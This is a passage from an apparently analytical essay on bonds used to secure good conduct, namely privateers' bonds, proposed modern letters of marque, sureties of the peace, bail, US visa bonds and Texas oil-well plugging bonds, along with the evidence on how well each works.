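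Even under this stronger penalty, a captor could profit from a low appraisal. Before the hearing, the district court had let the captors take the ship and cargo on bail, which meant leaving security for their appraised value. Story complained that appraisals were unreliable and often fraudulent. If goods worth $50,000 were appraised at $20,000, a captor could lose the case, pay the $20,000 and still be $30,000 ahead. Story wanted courts to sell the goods and hold the proceeds instead.

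The government also sued on the Fly's bond, and the case reached the U.S. Supreme Court as *Greeley and others v. The United States* (1823). The defendants had signed the bond on 17 December 1813. The government alleged that the George's cargo had been loaded in New Brunswick two days earlier, with the plan already in place. If so, the owners promised to obey the law after the smuggling had begun, and the prospect of losing the bond did not deter them. The case report doesn't give the penal sum, but the Fly's commission listed 20 men, which implies $5,000. The report calls Greeley and his fellow defendants the owners, whereas Story had named the captain and the lieutenant, so Greeley may have been a surety.

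The defendants first pleaded that they had kept the bond's conditions, and the government replied with its account of the fake capture. After further exchanges, the pleadings ended in a demurrer, in which one side accepts the other's facts for the sake of argument and disputes only whether they matter in law. The district court gave judgment for the government. The defendants then asked for a hearing "in Chancery", where a judge could apply the principles of equity and perhaps reduce what they owed, but the court refused.

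On appeal, the circuit judges disagreed and sent two questions to the Supreme Court. The first was whether a collusive capture that brought in banned goods broke the promise to observe the laws of the United States. The second was whether the defendants could claim an equity hearing under section 26 of the Judiciary Act of 1789 if the breach appeared on demurrer. The Court answered yes to the first and no to the second, without giving reasons.

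More than nine years had passed since the owners signed the bond. At the 7 percent discount rate in the earlier example, $5,000 paid nine years after signing is worth about $2,700 at the time of signing, unless a court adds interest.

### The whole sum or the proven loss

Courts of equity had long treated a penal sum as security for a loss. If a builder bound himself to pay £1,000 and his breach cost the customer £50, equity would usually make him pay only the £50. The defendants in *Greeley* presumably wanted the same treatment. The Court didn't give its reasons, but it may have thought this treatment didn't suit a bond for obedience to the law, where there is often no loss to measure.

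The difference could have been worth nearly the whole bond to the defendants. The fraud had failed, and the courts had given the government the ship and a valuable cargo, so a judge might have found that the George's voyage left the United States with very little uncompensated loss.

A bond deters breaches better when the holder owes the full sum than when he owes only the loss the government can prove. Suppose a smuggler expects to make $2,000 from a breach, with an even chance that the government will sue on the bond and win. If he would owe the full $5,000, his expected loss is $2,500, so he has a reason to stop. If he would owe only a proven loss of, say, $400, his expected loss is $200 and he goes ahead. A conduct bond that covers only proven losses does little to prevent smuggling, falsified records and narrowly avoided accidents, which break the rules without leaving a loss that is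 easy to measure.

Full forfeiture also has drawbacks. The 1812 bond covered any breach of American law by anyone on board, so under a strict reading a sailor's private keg of rum could have cost the owners $5,000. Such a large penalty for a small offence encourages prosecutors to overlook it. As with the Texas bar, once the bond is lost, a second and much worse offence adds nothing to the forfeiture.

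The 1812 bond covered damage done by a privateer, but it was payable to the United States, and the Act did not specify how a foreign merchant could collect on it. His practical remedy was to seek damages in the prize court.

*Greeley* was a narrow decision. The Court refused an equity hearing where the breach appeared on demurrer. It did not consider what should happen if a jury had decided disputed facts or if the breach had been trivial.

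### Privateers with foreign commissions

After the war, some American owners sent armed ships to attack Spanish and Portuguese trade under commissions from the new governments fighting for independence in South America. The United States was neutral, and these cruises often broke its neutrality laws. But American officials had not issued the commissions, so they could not revoke them and held no bonds.

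Arlyck (2012), in *Plaintiffs v. Privateers*, studied the lawsuits that followed between 1816 and 1822. In March 1817 Congress strengthened the neutrality law and gave customs collectors wider powers, including the power to take bonds from armed ships. Several months later the collector in Providence, Rhode Island, wrote to ask his counterpart in Boston whether he was taking such bonds, and he was not. Arlyck found no clear sign that collectors used their new powers.

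Criminal trials did not do much better. In 1818 the government failed to convict a well-known privateer commander named Taylor of piracy, and a New York newspaper accused the judges of dining with him during the case. John Quincy Adams, then Secretary of State, wrote in his diary about possible corruption among officials in Baltimore, where many of the ships came from. Prosecutors won a murder case against members of one prize crew, who had got drunk and thrown their captain overboard.

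The consuls of Spain and Portugal pursued privateers most persistently. Juan Stoughton, the Spanish consul in Boston, sued in federal court to recover a merchant ship and its cargo for their owners. He had to show that the privateer he blamed for the capture, the Mangore, had broken American neutrality law, so he needed evidence from its crew in Baltimore. The Spanish consul there sent him information and hired a lawyer to attend the crew's depositions. Arlyck lists nine cases of this kind that reached the Supreme Court between 1819 and 1825.

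The consuls had more reason to persist than the customs collectors did. A collector who demanded a bond annoyed powerful merchants in his own port and gained little. A consul acted for owners trying to recover their ships and cargoes, some worth a million dollars by Spanish accounts. His suits also threatened the privateers' prizes, while a $5,000 forfeiture took little of their value. But the suits were slow and expensive, and they worked only if the ship or its cargo turned up in an American port.

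### Did the incentives work?

Economists have judged privateering more favorably than the diplomats who dealt with it. Tabarrok argues that it was a form of contracting out, in which the government set the incentives and limits, rather than lawless private war. He says privateers helped win the American Revolution and the War of 1812, and that the practice declined after the federal government made their performance hard to monitor.

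His case is strongest for the prize court. Privateers earned money only from captures that a court had approved, so their pay depended on following the rules. Kert's findings partly support this. Courts often decided in a few weeks, and very few losers appealed. But she notes that the process tended to favour the captor, and that most appeals came from Spanish, Portuguese and Swedish claimants, who were officially neutral and should have been safe from capture.

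Leeson and Nowrasteh (2011), in *Efficient Plunder*, make a different argument, based on bargains between captor and victim. Hauling a prize to port was costly and a fight could wreck both ships, so privateers developed a system of ransom and parole. A merchant captain could agree to pay a ransom and sail on, which saved both sides money and destroyed less wealth. This may well have made plunder cheaper, but it is almost no evidence about the bonds, because a captor could strike an efficient bargain even with a ship he had no right to stop.

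There is plenty of evidence that privateers abused their licences, at least near the border. Kert ranks them among the worst smugglers there. Complaints of fake captures led the lieutenant governor of New Brunswick to stop issuing letters of marque early in 1813. In Maine, a two-ton open boat called the Lark arrived in Portland on the deck of the 140-ton ship it had supposedly captured. The local collector suspected that the capture was staged, but Kert writes that the collector could only recommend that the government revoke the licence.

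In January 1814 Secretary of State James Monroe banned letters of marque for vessels with fewer than 20 men, because small boats could easily hide in the local harbours. Smuggling by privateers fell as the war went on, and Kert thinks the ban may have helped. The Fly had captured the George about a week before the ban. An earlier ban might not have prevented this, because the Fly's commission listed exactly 20 men, though only 15 were on board.

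Nobody seems to have counted how often the government sued on a privateer's bond. The Act required a bond before each commission, so Kert's figure implies at least 1,172 bonds, with a combined penal sum of at least $5.9 million. *Greeley* shows that the government could win a suit, but not how likely a suit was. If suits were rare, the owners may have behaved well, or the collectors may not have pursued violations. Without a count, the chance of forfeiture is unknown, and so is the bond's effect on an owner's choices.

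Most maritime powers abolished privateering in the Paris Declaration of April 1856, but the United States, Spain, Mexico and Venezuela did not sign. Kert attributes the decline of privateering to peace, which made ordinary trade more attractive than raiding, and to steam-powered, iron-hulled navies, with which converted merchant ships could no longer compete. The abolition therefore doesn't by itself show that the system of control had failed.

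### Letters of marque for cartels and hackers

The US Constitution still allows Congress to grant letters of marque, and several members want to use the power against drug cartels and online criminals. Senator Mike Lee's *Cartel Marque and Reprisal Authorization Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), introduced in December 2025, would let the President commission private individuals and companies to seize cartel members and their property abroad. *Could There Be "Modern Pirates" In The U.S?* (Losey, 2026) lists it as S. 3567, with a House counterpart, H.R. 1238. Representative David Schweikert's *Scam Farms Marque and Reprisal Authorization Act of 2025* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) has the same design but targets groups that run online fraud, often with forced labour.

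Both bills require a security bond and let the President choose the amount, which must be "sufficient to ensure that the letter be executed according to the terms". They do not set a minimum, require independent sureties, specify what share of the bond a holder would forfeit for a breach, or provide for a court to rule on each seizure. Congress wrote the sum and the main controls into the 1812 Act, whereas these bills leave nearly all of that to the President.

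Lee's second bill, the U.S. Senate's *Cyber Letters of Marque and Reprisal Act* of July 2026, is more detailed. It would license private hackers to disrupt foreign groups that attack Americans online and to seize those groups' assets, including cryptocurrency. The President would again set the bond, and a holder who broke the terms would lose "part or all" of it, as specified in the letter. This is closer to a scale of penalties than to the all-or-nothing forfeiture in *Greeley*, but the President would write the scale separately for each licence. The hackers would have to keep a log of their activities and seizures, much like a privateer's journal, for at least five years, though the bill does not require anyone to inspect it.

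The bill lacks the most important control from 1812. It does not require a court to decide whether seized money belonged to a criminal before the hacker is paid. It also bars lawsuits over any act that the letter expressly authorises. If the President authorised a hacker to empty a particular account and it turned out to belong to an innocent foreign business, the business could not sue him. Nor would he forfeit the bond, since he had followed his instructions. A privateer's owners could have owed damages for the same kind of mistake if they had acted without probable cause.

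None of these bills has advanced far. KSL's *Mike Lee runs bill allowing American hackers to target foreign cyberthreats* reported in July 2026 that Lee's cartel bill had yet to advance and that his cyber bill had gone to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. PolicySoup's bill-tracking page, *H.R. 4988 (119th) Bill Overview*, shows the scam bill still in a House committee. *Missed the Marque* (Hardy, 2026) described the cyber bill in September as "going nowhere".

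President Trump's memorandum *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (White House, August 2026) started a programme that lets vetted companies hack foreign criminal groups under federal supervision, without letters of marque. Officials must approve every operation in writing and review each company at least once a year. The two departments in charge may require a company to keep a bond or escrow of at least $1 million, which it forfeits if it breaches its contract. The companies get no share of what they seize, so they have less reason to plunder than privateers did.

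The programme is meant to attract both large companies and small specialist ones. Hardy gives Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit as an example of the expertise the government should want. A million dollars could be a serious sum for a small security firm, but it would be negligible for a company the size of Microsoft. The $1 million is only a minimum, so the departments could ask large companies for more.

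Hardy also points out that the memorandum never defines the non-compliance that would make a company forfeit its bond. This could matter most after an accident. A company that finds it has hit an American's computer by mistake must stop and tell the government immediately. If the mistake itself counts as non-compliance, the company could lose at least $1 million by reporting it, and might prefer to keep quiet. The memorandum gave officials 60 days, until 11 October 2026, to write the operating procedures, which could exempt honest, promptly reported mistakes.

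## Sureties of the peace and bail: bonds on individuals

English magistrates could demand a bond from someone who had committed no crime and was not applying for a licence. Under a surety of the peace, a person who seemed likely to hurt a neighbour promised to pay the Crown a sum of money if he broke the peace. American states inherited the practice, and several applied it to people who carried weapons. Bail works similarly, but the person promises to return to court. Bail is also much better studied than privateers' bonds, because courts record who appeared.

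### Sworn fear

In Book IV of his *Commentaries on the Laws of England* (1769), William Blackstone treats the surety of the peace as a way to prevent crimes rather than punish them. Anyone could demand one by swearing to a justice of the peace that he had good reason, such as threats, to fear that a particular person would kill or injure him. Wives could demand one against their husbands. The justice could then make the suspect guarantee his conduct by "finding pledges or securities", a phrase from Blackstone that the U.S. Supreme Court quoted in *United States v. Rahimi* (2024).

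Justices could also act on what they saw themselves. According to the Maryland State Archives' *Surety for the Peace*, an old English manual for justices, they could demand sureties from people who fought or threatened to burn down a house in front of them. Even an exchange of "hot words" was enough, because such quarrels often turned violent.

The suspect made his promise in a recognizance, a formal admission of a debt to the Crown. At least two other people usually signed too. According to the manual, they should be "Subsidie-men", meaning people with enough property to pay the Crown's taxes. If the suspect refused, the justice sent him to prison until he found sureties.

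According to Blackstone, someone bound to keep the peace forfeited the surety by using violence or threats against the person who had demanded it. If the recognizance was general, any other unlawful act that tended to breach the peace also forfeited it. According to an early legal manual in the Linguistic DNA collection, the court then sent the recognizance to the Exchequer, which collected the debt, so the money went to the Crown, not the victim. The manual also covers new sureties for someone who had forfeited the first.

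A merchant who disliked the terms of a privateer's bond could keep his ship in port, but someone bound to keep the peace could not opt out, even if he had done nothing wrong. Feldman (2009) writes that English magistrates can bind over a person "of previously unblemished reputation", who may have come to court only as a witness. They might set a bond of £100 for a fixed period, and can imprison him if he refuses. A mistaken order is a nuisance to someone with money or loyal friends, but it can put a poor stranger in jail.

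The power still exists in some places. The Supreme Court of Canada confirmed in 1954 that justices there have it independently of the criminal code (Kilpatrick, 2001, *A History of the Common Law Peace Bond*). The Massachusetts Legislature's *Chapter 275* still provides for recognizances to keep the peace and for committing people who refuse to give them.

### Carrying a pistol in Massachusetts

An 1836 Massachusetts law covered people who carried a pistol, a sword, a dagger or a similar weapon when they had no good reason to expect an attack on themselves, their family or their property. Anyone else with reasonable cause to fear injury or a breach of the peace could complain, and a magistrate could then make the armed person find sureties. Firearms Research Center's *1836 Mass. Rev. Stat. 750, ch. 134, § 16* gives the maximum term as six months. At least seven other states passed similar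 laws, according to a California legal brief that Cramer quotes.

Under the Maine State Legislature's *Prevention of Crimes*, the magistrate questioned the complainant and any witnesses under oath and had the complainant sign a written statement. If he found just cause for fear, he ordered an arrest, heard the accused and set the amount of the bond. The bond could last up to a year, and a court could later forgive the penalty.

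The Massachusetts law was milder than the old English practice in one respect, because it exempted anyone with a reasonable fear of attack. The Maryland State Archives manual, by contrast, says a justice may bind people who carry guns even if they armed themselves for defence in a private quarrel, since they could have demanded a surety from their enemy instead.

These laws became important again in the U.S. Supreme Court case *New York State Rifle & Pistol Association v. Bruen* (2022). New York licensed people to carry concealed handguns only if they could show "proper cause", meaning a special need for self-defence. The Court struck this requirement down by six votes to three, applying a test of whether gun laws fit the country's historical tradition. New York had cited the surety laws as a precedent because they too treated people differently depending on whether they had a reason to be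 armed.

The majority thought the laws showed the opposite. Everyone began with a right to carry, and only a specific complaint could burden it. Even then, the accused could post a bond and go on carrying his pistol. New York, by contrast, made every applicant prove a need in advance, and those who failed couldn't carry at all.

The justices also disagreed about enforcement. The majority said there was little evidence that anyone enforced the laws. It knew of one recorded case, in which a justice of the peace declined to require a surety even though the complainant said the armed man had threatened to kill him. A scholar's search of nineteenth-century newspapers had found only a handful of others, all against black defendants, whom officials may have singled out. Justice Breyer's dissent replied that the lack of cases could equally mean that people obeyed the laws.

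Both explanations fit the record, as they do for the privateers' bonds. Justices did demand sureties of the peace in other matters. In *Knowles v. Davis* (Massachusetts, 1861), a justice had required them from a man accused of peddling without a licence. But this is little evidence of how often anyone used the weapons law. A frightened neighbour had to complain in public about an armed man, who could stay armed if he found sureties. Some neighbours probably thought it safer to say nothing.

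In *Rahimi*, the U.S. Supreme Court used the same laws differently. Federal law bans people from having guns while they are under certain domestic violence restraining orders, and the Court voted eight to one to uphold the ban for people whom a court has found to be a credible threat. The Court described surety laws as a form of preventive justice that covered domestic abuse and the misuse of guns. It considered them together with "going armed" laws, which punished people who terrified the public with weapons, and concluded that the state may temporarily disarm someone who poses a clear threat.

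Justice Thomas's main objection in dissent was that surety laws didn't disarm anyone who posted the bond. He described them as in effect a fine on certain behaviour, because a man who threatened someone could either keep the peace or lose the money. *Albert Alschuler Writes About Bruen and Rahimi* quotes the view that before the mid-1970s government intervention over domestic violence "practically did not exist". If that is right, few wives got the protection that Blackstone said they could demand.

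### Bail and the bondsman

A court that grants money bail lets a defendant go home before trial but takes his money if he misses a hearing. Many American defendants can't raise the full sum, so they pay a commercial bondsman a nonrefundable fee, typically about 10 percent of the bail. If a defendant disappears, the bondsman owes the court the whole bail unless he brings the defendant back within a set time. The bondsman therefore has a reason to phone clients before hearings, get relatives to guarantee the debt, and send someone after a client who runs.

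In *The Fugitive* (2004), Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok tested whether this works, using data on felony defendants in large American counties. Some defendants had used a bondsman, some had paid the court, and others had been released on their own recognizance, a promise to return with no money up front. Because courts don't assign bail at random, Helland and Tabarrok matched defendants with similar charges, criminal records and other characteristics.

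Defendants with a bondsman were 28 percent less likely to miss court than similar defendants released on their own recognizance. If 25 in every 100 would otherwise have missed court, about 18 would do so with a bondsman. Those who did miss court were 53 percent less likely to stay at large for a long time.

Comparing kinds of bail shows more about the effect of the money itself. Defendants who deposited a fraction of their bail with the court did only slightly better than those who deposited nothing. Defendants who paid the full amount in cash appeared about as reliably as bondsmen's clients, but were harder to recapture if they fled. Overall, a bondsman's client was 64 percent less likely to become a long-term fugitive than a defendant on cash bail.

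A bondsman meets the client and his family and may turn him away over signs of unreliability that don't appear in court data, so matching can't account for them. Some of the 28 percent could come from this selection. Selection probably explains less of the gap in recapture, since private pursuit is an obvious cause of that gap.

Ouss and Stevenson found no such benefit from money in Philadelphia. In February 2018 the district attorney announced that his office would stop requesting money bail for certain offences. Magistrates still had the final say, but the change made release without money or supervision 22 percent more likely, according to the earlier version of Ouss and Stevenson's *Does Cash Bail Deter Misconduct?* The study used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one over the same period.

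The reform sharply reduced the use of low cash bail but had no effect on how many people stayed in jail. This makes it a good test of the financial incentive, because a reform that also frees more people can increase missed hearings simply because more defendants are free to miss them. In the published version (2023), Ouss and Stevenson found no evidence that the money had deterred missed hearings or new crimes.

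Ouss and Stevenson also used the fact that Philadelphia assigns defendants to magistrates almost at random. Lenient magistrates cut their use of cash bail substantially after the reform. They had already been releasing the safest defendants without bail, so any harm from releasing more people without it should have shown up among their defendants, but Ouss and Stevenson found none.

The Philadelphia result comes from small sums and a fairly small change. Suppose a reform releases ten more defendants in every hundred without bail, and bail would have kept one of those ten from missing court. The overall rate of missed hearings would rise by one percentage point, which is hard to detect. The reform also provides no evidence about defendants with $100,000 at stake.

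Both studies can still be right, because they measured different things. Philadelphia defendants generally deposited 10 percent of their bail with the court itself, and bondsmen had almost no role. A deposit adds to what the defendant could lose, but it doesn't provide anyone to look for him. A bondsman makes running more likely to fail, which raises q rather than K in the condition for taking care. Helland and Tabarrok's weak result for deposits fits the Philadelphia finding. Their result for full cash bail suggests that a large enough deposit may have some effect, although people who can pay in full are likely to differ from those who can't.

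A larger reform in Kentucky, which bans commercial bondsmen, mostly supports the finding on crime. The reform released low-level defendants automatically. In *No Money No Problems*, Albright (2025) found that the rate of release without money bail more than tripled, rising by 50 percentage points. In the 2022 version, Albright found no significant effect on rearrests and could rule out an increase of more than 1.68 percentage points. But the reform was worthwhile only if one missed hearing did less harm than 26 days of detention, which implies that missed hearings did rise. Some of that increase may have come from having more defendants out of jail rather than from the loss of the financial incentive.

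The Bail Project's *The False Promise of Bail* (2025) also found, in one city, that most defendants returned to court however they had been released. The group pays people's bail and campaigns against the system, and its study reports an association rather than a causal effect. Still, most people who miss court probably do so because they forget the date or can't get time off work, not because they have decided to flee and lose the deposit. For them, a phone call may do more than a larger bond.

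### A deposit to enter the United States

Since August 2025 the United States has used bonds as a condition of entry. The programme covers business and tourist visas for citizens of designated countries, which officials choose for high rates of overstaying or for poor identity checks and information sharing. It started with Malawi and Zambia, then added The Gambia, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *US State Department plans to impose bonds on tourism and business visas* (2025). By the summer of 2026 it covered 50 countries, most in Africa.

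The State Department's *Visas* (2026), a rule that took effect on 3 August, made the programme permanent. A consular officer decides that the applicant qualifies for a visa and then sets a bond of $10,000, $15,000 or $20,000. AP's *US to make visa bond requirements permanent, affecting mostly African countries* (2026) reported that the pilot had used $5,000, $10,000 and $15,000. The applicant pays the full bond in dollars before getting the visa, and the government refunds it without interest if he leaves on time.

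No surety is involved, but the chance of detecting a breach should be high because bonded travellers must arrive and leave through commercial airports, where the government records departures. An automated check flags possible breaches. The Department of Homeland Security then decides whether a breach occurred, and the traveller can appeal.

The traveller loses the full amount if he stays too long, asks for an extension late, or fails to leave within ten days after the government refuses one. He also loses it if he applies for asylum. Seeking asylum is lawful, so this condition penalises something quite different from breaking a promise to go home. A visitor whose country becomes dangerous during his trip might have to give up $15,000 to ask for protection.

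The State Department counted 45,488 overstays from the 50 countries in the 2024 fiscal year, and fewer than 50 in the first ten months of the pilot. It concluded that bonds are effective.

Much of the fall came from a drop in visitors. The department issued 83 percent fewer of these visas to applicants from the 50 countries than in the same ten months a year earlier. Around 20,000 applications required a bond, and slightly under half led to a payment, for a total of about $115 million, or roughly $12,000 per payment. Refusal to pay can explain a fall of about half among those who applied. The rest must have other causes, such as people not applying or other visa restrictions.

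The drop in visas can't account for the whole change, because if overstays had fallen only in line with visas, there would have been about 6,400 in ten months. Fewer than 50 overstays on nearly 10,000 paid bonds is a rate of about half a percent. Before the programme, *Ghana overtakes Nigeria in US visa overstay rates* (Africanews, 2024) put the rate at 9.88 percent for Nigerian visitors in 2019 and at 19 percent for Togo.

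But the half-percent figure is hard to interpret. Most of the 50 countries joined partway through, and officers can admit a visitor for up to a year, so some travellers weren't yet due to leave. The baseline is also probably too high. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Entry Exit Overstay Report* (2026) gives 482,954 suspected overstays from all countries still in the U.S. at the end of the 2024 fiscal year, but 427,204 by the following February, after some people had left or gained legal status. NFAP's *Analysis of DHS Overstay Report* (2025) found that the suspected overstay rate for students and exchange visitors fell by 42 percent over 15 months as the records were updated.

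People who paid the bond also differ from those who didn't. Someone who plans to overstay has a good reason not to hand over $15,000, while someone with a business to return to knows he will get it back. The bond may therefore have screened out likely overstayers without changing the behaviour of anyone who travelled. It also keeps out honest people who can't raise the money. At Nigeria's 2019 overstay rate, a random cut in visitors would exclude about nine people who would have left on time for every one who would have overstayed.

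Because the expansion was gradual, researchers could compare the first countries with those that joined months later, before and after each date, much as Ouss and Stevenson did. They would need to follow each group until everyone's permitted stay had ended, and to count the people who never came. For now, the safest conclusion is that people who posted the bond rarely overstayed during the period counted. The department says there is no reliable basis for estimating how many travellers will breach their bonds.

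The bond amounts are based on the cost of removing someone, which the government estimates at about $18,042. Only the $20,000 bond covers that cost, and even that may not deter someone who expects to stay and work for five years.

### Scaling a bond to the payer's wealth

The usual objection to all these bonds is that they sort people by wealth. The Reason Foundation's *The effects of cash bail on crime and court appearances*, which accepts cash bail in some circumstances, says many defendants stay in jail only because they can't pay. Bodenhorn (2024), in *Cash Bail and Trial Outcomes in an Early Twentieth-Century Southern Police Court*, found that defendants who didn't post bail were no more likely to be convicted. But among defendants who served time, those who had posted bail served 6 percent as long as those who hadn't. Some of the others ended up on a chain gang, and they tended to have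 poorly paid jobs.

Defenders of bonds can reply that the amount need not be the same for everyone. Maine's magistrates set the sum in each case. A surety of the peace could also depend on reputation instead of cash, since a poor man whose neighbours trusted him might persuade two of them to sign. That would have been little use to a newcomer, or to anyone whose friends were as poor as he was.

The visa programme varies its bonds only slightly. The default is $15,000, and the officer reduces it to $10,000 if the applicant can't afford that but can still pay for the trip. The officer raises it to $20,000 if the applicant seems likely to overstay, for instance because of his contacts in the United States. Wealth alone doesn't raise it. An executive with $20 million would normally post $15,000, less than a thousandth of his fortune, while a nurse with $20,000 might have to post $10,000, half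 her savings.

Forfeiting a bond of 10 percent of wealth would cost the executive $2 million and the nurse $2,000. This makes the loss more equal but may not deter them equally. If the nurse could earn an extra $12,000 by overstaying, a $2,000 bond would stop her only if she had other reasons to go home. The executive probably has little to gain from overstaying, so the $2 million would mostly discourage him from visiting. Lowering the bond for poor applicants lets more of them in but weakens their incentive to comply, unless they also gain less from misconduct.

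Scaling makes more sense when the gain from misconduct grows with wealth, as it often does for companies. A safety shortcut that cuts costs by 1 percent saves $10,000 a year for a firm that spends $1 million and $100 million for one that spends $10 billion. A bond set as a share of spending or revenue would grow with that gain, whereas a flat sum large enough to deter the second firm would shut out the first. The authority would have to base the bond on the whole corporate group, because otherwise a rich company could apply through a new subsidiary with almost nothing in its accounts.

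## Oil wells in Texas: what happened when a bond became compulsory

When an oil or gas well stops producing, someone has to plug it. Workers take out the old equipment and seal the hole at several depths so that oil and gas can't leak upwards. An unplugged well can release methane and contaminate groundwater. Plugging usually costs tens of thousands of dollars, and the bill is due only after the well has stopped earning money. By then a small operator may be bankrupt or impossible to find.

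A well with no solvent, traceable operator is "orphaned", and it generally stays open until a government pays to plug it. In Resources Radio's *How Do Oil Wells Become Orphans*, the economist Sarah Armitage said the United States has around 120,000 documented orphaned wells and perhaps another 300,000 to 800,000 that are not fully documented. The judgment-proof problem is unusually predictable here because every well eventually needs plugging. Texas responded with a compulsory bond, and the way the state phased it in makes its effect on firms fairly easy to measure.

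### The law of 2001

Texas had required bonds from some operators since 1991. In June 2001 the legislature extended the requirement to all of them, and in March 2002 the Railroad Commission, which regulates the state's oil and gas industry, began to enforce it.

The House Research Organization's *Amending financial security requirements for oil and gas well operators* (2003), a briefing for Texas legislators, describes the options under the 2001 law. An operator could file a bond of $2 for each foot of each well's depth, or cover all its wells with one "blanket" bond of $25,000 for up to 10 wells, $50,000 for 11 to 99, or $250,000 for 100 or more. Instead of a bond, it could provide a letter of credit or a cash deposit for the same amount.

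The law also let operators pay a yearly fee instead of posting a bond. An operator with a clean pollution record that couldn't find a bond at a reasonable price could pay $1,000. People called this the "good guy" option, although supporters of a later amendment complained that only a handful of applicants had got through the paperwork. Any other operator could pay 12.5 percent of the bond it would have posted. For ten wells that came to $3,125 a year, compared with $750 to $1,250 for a surety bond at the 3 to 5 percent that one broker quotes. An operator would probably choose the fee only if sureties had turned it down or wanted a much higher premium. As with an entry fee, operators who paid it had no deposit to recover by plugging their wells.

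### How the start date reveals the effect

Each Texas operator renews its licence once a year, in a month the commission assigns. An operator due in February 2002 could operate for another year without a bond, while one due in March had to file one immediately. By the end of February 2003, the requirement applied to every operator.

Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used this schedule to measure the bond's effects. To study closures, he compared firms whose renewals came shortly before March 2002 with firms whose renewals came shortly after. To study production, he compared, within the same month, firms that already had a bond with firms that didn't need one yet. A fall in the oil price would have affected both groups at the same time, so it can't explain a difference between them.

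The comparison works only if firms couldn't choose their renewal months. In the *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There’s No Tomorrow”*, Boomhower reports no sign that they had moved their dates, and firms with different months had similar output and similar numbers of leases. (A lease is the right to drill on a particular tract of land.)

Boomhower used the commission's files to match monthly production on every lease to licence filings, orphaned wells and penalties for breaking the rules. The data covered 10,489 operators, most of them small. Four-fifths had revenue below about $1.05 million a year and a fifth had less than $27,000, while the largest took in almost $2.3 billion.

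### Who left and what changed

The bond became compulsory in 2002, counting years from March to February. It raised the share of firms leaving the industry that year by 5 to 7 percentage points, from a base of around 10 percent. With roughly 6,000 renewals a year, that means 300 to 400 extra departures. Boomhower's exit rates for firms already producing before 1997 show that these were mostly small firms.

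| Size of operator | Left in 2001 | Left in 2002 | Left in 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |

Exit rates fell below their old level in 2003 and stayed low for years, so the bond seems to have caused a single wave of exits. Many of the firms that left were probably close to leaving anyway.

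Output from the smallest four-fifths of firms fell by about 5 percent when the bond became compulsory for them. When Boomhower ran the same test on the three years before and after, renewing a licence had almost no effect on output.

Much of the oil passed to new operators. Among leases belonging to the smallest three-fifths of firms, 15.6 percent got a new operator in the year the bond became compulsory, compared with 9 percent in the surrounding years. The increase was larger for the better leases, from 3.9 to 12.8 percent. The extra sales clustered in the month of the owner's renewal and the two months before it, when a firm that couldn't get a bond would have been looking for a buyer. Leases belonging to the largest firms changed hands no more often than usual.

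The environmental record improved too. Departing firms orphaned about 0.08 wells per lease they had operated before the bond became compulsory, and about 0.025 afterwards. Newly orphaned wells fell from around 16 a month to 3. Violations of the two main water-protection rules fell by 22 to 24 percent, and blowouts, in which oil or gas escapes uncontrollably from a well, fell by 69 percent relative to the number of active drilling rigs.

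These environmental results are less secure than the ones for exit and output because they compare Texas before and after the law and don't use the staggered renewals, so they could reflect something else that changed at the same time. Boomhower checked every other rule the commission adopted in 2001 and 2002 and found mostly procedural changes. He also used Louisiana, which had no such reform, as a comparison. This left the fall in orphaning almost the same but shrank the fall in blowouts to 51 percent.

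The result for violations is the least certain, because the estimate is only about twice its standard error. Boomhower also dates the fall in violations and blowouts from June 2001, nine months before any firm had to file under the new rule. Firms may have started to clean up their records before they sought a bond, but the data can't confirm that.

The true improvement in orphaned wells may be larger than the estimate. The state's list of these wells, as of March 2014, omits some that the state had already plugged. Wells orphaned in the 1990s had been waiting longest to be plugged, so they are probably the most likely to be missing, which would make the years before the bond look better than they were.

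### What an orphaned well costs

Boomhower estimates that one orphaned well causes about $120,000 of damage, in 2012 dollars. If the bond caused the whole fall of 13 orphaned wells a month, it prevented around $19 million of damage a year.

Nearly all of the $120,000 comes from the risk to drinking water. He assumes that an orphaned well has about a 3 percent chance of contaminating a water source, and multiplies this by the $4.3 million that Texas households said in a survey they would collectively pay to prevent one such case. He warns that the figures depend on strong assumptions. Methane adds only $2,300, less than the $14,300 he assumes for plugging and cleaning up the site. Raimi and Cilento (2026) similarly found in *Costs and Benefits of Decommissioning Orphaned Oil and Gas Wells* that decommissioning cost more than the methane benefit in 75 to 80 percent of cases, though only a few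 wells had methane measurements. The case for making operators plug every well therefore depends mostly on the risk to groundwater.

### Why modest bonds had an effect

A $25,000 bond for ten wells is far below the harm those wells could do, so it is a little surprising that it changed so much. The likely explanation is that operators had to satisfy a surety as well as the state. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), a summary of the study, says that insurers set premiums by looking at a driller's ability to pay for environmental damage and its safety history. (The study calls the policy an insurance requirement, although Texas actually asked for a bond or one of the alternatives.)

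A surety that backs a small driller with old wells will probably never recover its money if the driller abandons them, so it has good reason to examine the driller closely before signing. A firm with a poor record would face a high premium, a demand for collateral, or a refusal. It could then improve, sell its leases or shut down.

Small firms committed fewer violations after the bond became compulsory, but according to the American Economic Association, better practice explains only part of the fall. Many small drillers cut production, and those with the worst environmental records left the industry. Boomhower found that most of their production went to larger firms with better records. Some high-cost production stopped altogether, and he thinks its social cost may have been greater than its benefit.

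The bond worked partly by moving wells from careless operators to careful ones, which raises the average level of care even if no operator changes its behaviour. This requires careful operators who are willing to buy. Texas had thousands of firms, so a departing driller could usually find a buyer for a decent lease. In an industry with only three or four licensees, excluding the worst one might mean losing a quarter of the output.

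### Rare disasters and large firms

The Texas study covers harms that happen often enough to measure. The state's records listed 533 blowouts between 1990 and early 2014, or around 22 a year. Ten years of data would almost certainly not have shown whether the bond also changed the chance of an accident that happens once in fifty years. The largest blanket bond for ordinary onshore wells was $250,000, so the study gives no direct evidence about bonds of $1 billion.

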